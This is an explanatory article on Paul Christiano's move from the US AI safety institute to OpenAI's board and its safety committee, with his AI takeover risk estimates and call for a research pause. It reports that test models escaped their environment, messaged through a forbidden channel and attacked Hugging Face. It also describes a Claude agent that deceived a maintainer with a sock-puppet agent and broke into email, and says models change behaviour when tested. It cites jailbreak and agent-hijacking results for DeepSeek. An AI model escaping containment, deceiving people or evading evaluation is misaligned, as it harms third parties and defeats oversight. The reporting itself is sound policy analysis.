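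According to NIST, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and would defend American companies against what the administration considered burdensome foreign rules. It would also assess AI systems from rival countries, including checking them for hidden security flaws and foreign influence.

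Yet the core of Christiano's job remained, and he stayed on through the change. CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Raimondo's department had described his work in terms of national security from the start, and the Trump administration also wanted that part of AI safety.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published at the end of September 2025, illustrates the new priorities. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.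 Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the American models.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, a kind of test the old institute had not emphasised. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI. CAISI's job includes promoting American companies, which gives it a motive to make a Chinese rival look bad, so outsiders have reason to check its comparisons. Still, a slightly unfair choice of tests could not explain a gap as large as that between 94% and 8%.

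Appointments there remained political. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to make a former Anthropic researcher the director of CAISI, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026). Anthropic was by then in open conflict with the government because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Critics had objected to Christiano two years earlier mainly because of his philosophy, but this time having worked at Anthropic seems to have been enough to cause trouble.

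Christiano describes himself as a former technical lead of both the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI, and a current technical adviser to CAISI. He therefore gave up the senior post some time after June 2025, though the exact date does not seem to be public. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research, and limited his government work to one day a week.

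## Why did he join OpenAI's board while advising the government?

Christiano returned to OpenAI in an oversight role on 9 September 2026. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, and Christiano also became a non-voting observer on that company's board.

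Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he became a director of both organisations, but he has no vote on the company's board. Almost every other director sits on both boards, and OpenAI had promised two states that it would have a second director who did not.

### What can the committee do?

OpenAI made that promise in October 2025, when it reorganised its business. Until then the nonprofit had controlled all of OpenAI, at least on paper. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the company's original plan, explained the changes in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded that November. OpenAI had first proposed making the nonprofit a minority shareholder that would support causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, insisted that the nonprofit keep much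 more power.

The foundation appoints the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity.

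The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and OpenAI agreed to give it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can stop the release of a model even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee OpenAI described in 2024 was weaker. It made recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive.

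California also required that, within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair sit only on the foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same requirement as two directors, including the chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was still the only such director when the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance, shortly before Christiano's appointment. Christiano appears to be the second, appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. If so, he could not have counted toward the requirement while holding a full seat on the company's board.

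Kolter testified in Elon Musk's court case against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. It isn't publicly known when this happened or what worried the committee. The committee had four members in late 2025, all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the right of approval extends.

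This uncertainty matters most for models that OpenAI has not released. The agreement with California covers oversight of development as well as release, but the only drastic step it names is halting a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in internal testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

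### His reasons for joining

Christiano gave his reasons on the day of his appointment, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He began with the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months. Christiano was less sure and thought it could take between several months and several years.

After that, progress could compound in the way METR later warned about at Anthropic. It might still slow, because new ideas get harder to find and computing power is limited. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain, but thought the compounding might be strong enough to overcome both. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected the result to be superintelligence,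 meaning AI much better than people at almost everything.

His other concern was reinforcement learning. An agent trained to collect reward may come to pursue a different goal that is only correlated with reward. People could then be an obstacle to that goal, and the agent might achieve it better by gaining power and resources, undermining their control and hiding what it had done.

Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. He described one in November, when he gave three public lectures in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. To persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and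 supported the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The incident is good evidence that an agent will deceive people who obstruct its task, but not that it wants power for any other purpose.

He also warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is partly why ARC had tested models' abilities instead of their intentions.

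Rapid progress would make alignment harder just as mistakes became more dangerous. Christiano expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without much better alignment, and said most people could then die. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He thought an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, but that companies could do a lot without waiting for it. They could slow down when necessary, share evidence about the dangers and work towards common safety standards. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

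### Did his estimates change?

Christiano gave several figures between September and November. They are easy to confuse because they cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions about what companies will do. The first lecture was on 9 November, and Wells (2026) quoted it at length in *Driverless*. Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came out a week later.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Assumption | His estimate |
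|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | Everything considered | 4% |
| 9 September | The same, within three years | Everything considered | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover within three years | Companies build AI as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
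| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Companies take no precautions that slow them much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | Development does not slow | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is close to the loss of control he had written about in September, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable.

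In his three-year estimate of 15%, Christiano allowed for the chance that companies or governments would slow things down. He assumed they would not when he compared the odds to a coin flip, so the comparison does not mean that his estimate had jumped to 50%. Even 15% was high by his earlier standards, since in 2023 he had put the total risk of an AI takeover at 22%.

His one-year estimate probably did rise, but it is unclear by how much. "More like 10% than 1%" is a loose comparison, and 4% already fits it if closeness is measured by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only 2.5 times 4%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quoted him giving "maybe 20 percent" for the next year, but that was the chance of something broader, that AI problems stop people from living normally, including through collateral damage. No other coverage seems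 to report the figure, so it deserves little weight.

Christiano said that events had changed his view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. These are good reasons to think that AI research is accelerating, but they are weaker evidence about a takeover because neither shows what very capable systems would try to do.

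The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, except for how soon they would arrive. On the podcast, Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his figures are not OpenAI's or the board's.

### The case for stopping work on algorithms

Christiano told Patel that labs should immediately stop improving their algorithms for pre-training (the initial training on text) and reinforcement learning until they could protect the results. He thought fixing their security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12.

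His argument depends on companies being able to slow down later. If a company close to superintelligence sees alarming test results, it ought to stop. But if a rival has stolen its model or methods, the rival can carry on, which gives the company a strong reason to keep going despite the warning signs. Algorithms are a particular problem because someone who copies the method can use it elsewhere.

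He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gotten into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and reached internal messages or OpenAI's shared code. In his account, the intruders had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. A foreign intelligence service could presumably take at least as much.

One objection to a pause is that it would help China catch up. Christiano's answer was that continuing with weak security itself harms American national security, since an adversary could steal the advances and race ahead when American companies slowed down. This is convincing for advances a rival would steal, but less convincing for discoveries it would make on its own, and a pause of up to a year would give Chinese labs time to make some.

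He also had doubts about what the companies would do with more powerful systems. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expected better training rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but he didn't think any single current approach had a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would work out a solution during the period of rapid progress. A pause would at least give people more time to prepare for that.

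Christiano admitted that few people share his view on pausing. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not say what anyone's position was.

### Two roles at once

When he joined the board, Christiano was also a senior technical adviser to CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In his statement on joining, he gave his reasons for wanting the board seat but did not mention CAISI, so he has not explained why he kept the government post.

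He was probably still an adviser in September, because the foundation described the post in the present tense. Axios used the past tense, but the same article was wrong about his board seats. There seems to be no public announcement since then that he has left CAISI, and no recent confirmation that he is still there.

The recusal is broad, and it needs to be, because if it covered only OpenAI, Christiano could still help the government test unreleased models from Anthropic or Google while serving on a competitor's board. But evaluating models was his main work in government, so it is unclear how much he can now do for CAISI. He might give general advice on testing standards, though even that could affect OpenAI.

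In 2024 he resigned from Anthropic's trust before taking his first government job. Two years later he kept both his OpenAI board seat and his government advisory role, and relied on recusal. This is a looser arrangement, though it is easier to defend for an adviser who works one day a week than for the head of AI safety. In a LessWrong discussion of his statement, he said he owns no OpenAI equity and owned none when he joined NIST. He therefore has no shares that would gain from favourable treatment, but he still has duties to both organisations.

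### Is it better to work from inside?

On 8 October 2026, a month after Christiano's appointment, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the companies' staff. An employee's work can make a company's models more powerful whatever the employee intends, and the company loses that work when the employee leaves. As a director, Christiano doesn't train models. If he resigned, OpenAI would probably have to replace him to meet its commitments to the two states, and might choose someone less worried about AI.

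One person in the LessWrong discussion made a similar distinction, calling technical work at OpenAI unethical but the board role defensible. Others disagreed. A commenter who, like Christiano, had been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that the connection had led safety researchers, including the two of them, to behave with less integrity. The commenter then left Constellation, a research centre where Christiano's ideas were influential. Another thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions even if they could no longer speak freely, as long as others stayed independent.

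Christiano's record gave the critics some grounds for concern. When he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which barred departing staff from disparaging the company. He did not discuss this publicly until commenters asked about it in September 2026. One person who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable.

Two months after joining the board, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He then called on OpenAI and its competitors to stop part of their research. Wilkins thought such warnings made little sense from someone who stayed on the board, and asked why a person who believed them would not spend every hour trying to shut the technology down. But sitting on a committee that can block releases is one way to slow a company down, and as a foundation director Christiano has duties to its mission and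 the public rather than to shareholders. It is harder to say whether he can change what OpenAI does.

So far there is no public evidence either way. On 28 September, less than three weeks after he joined, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The committee had the power to delay the first model and to block the second, but no public account seems to describe what it did in either case or how Christiano voted.
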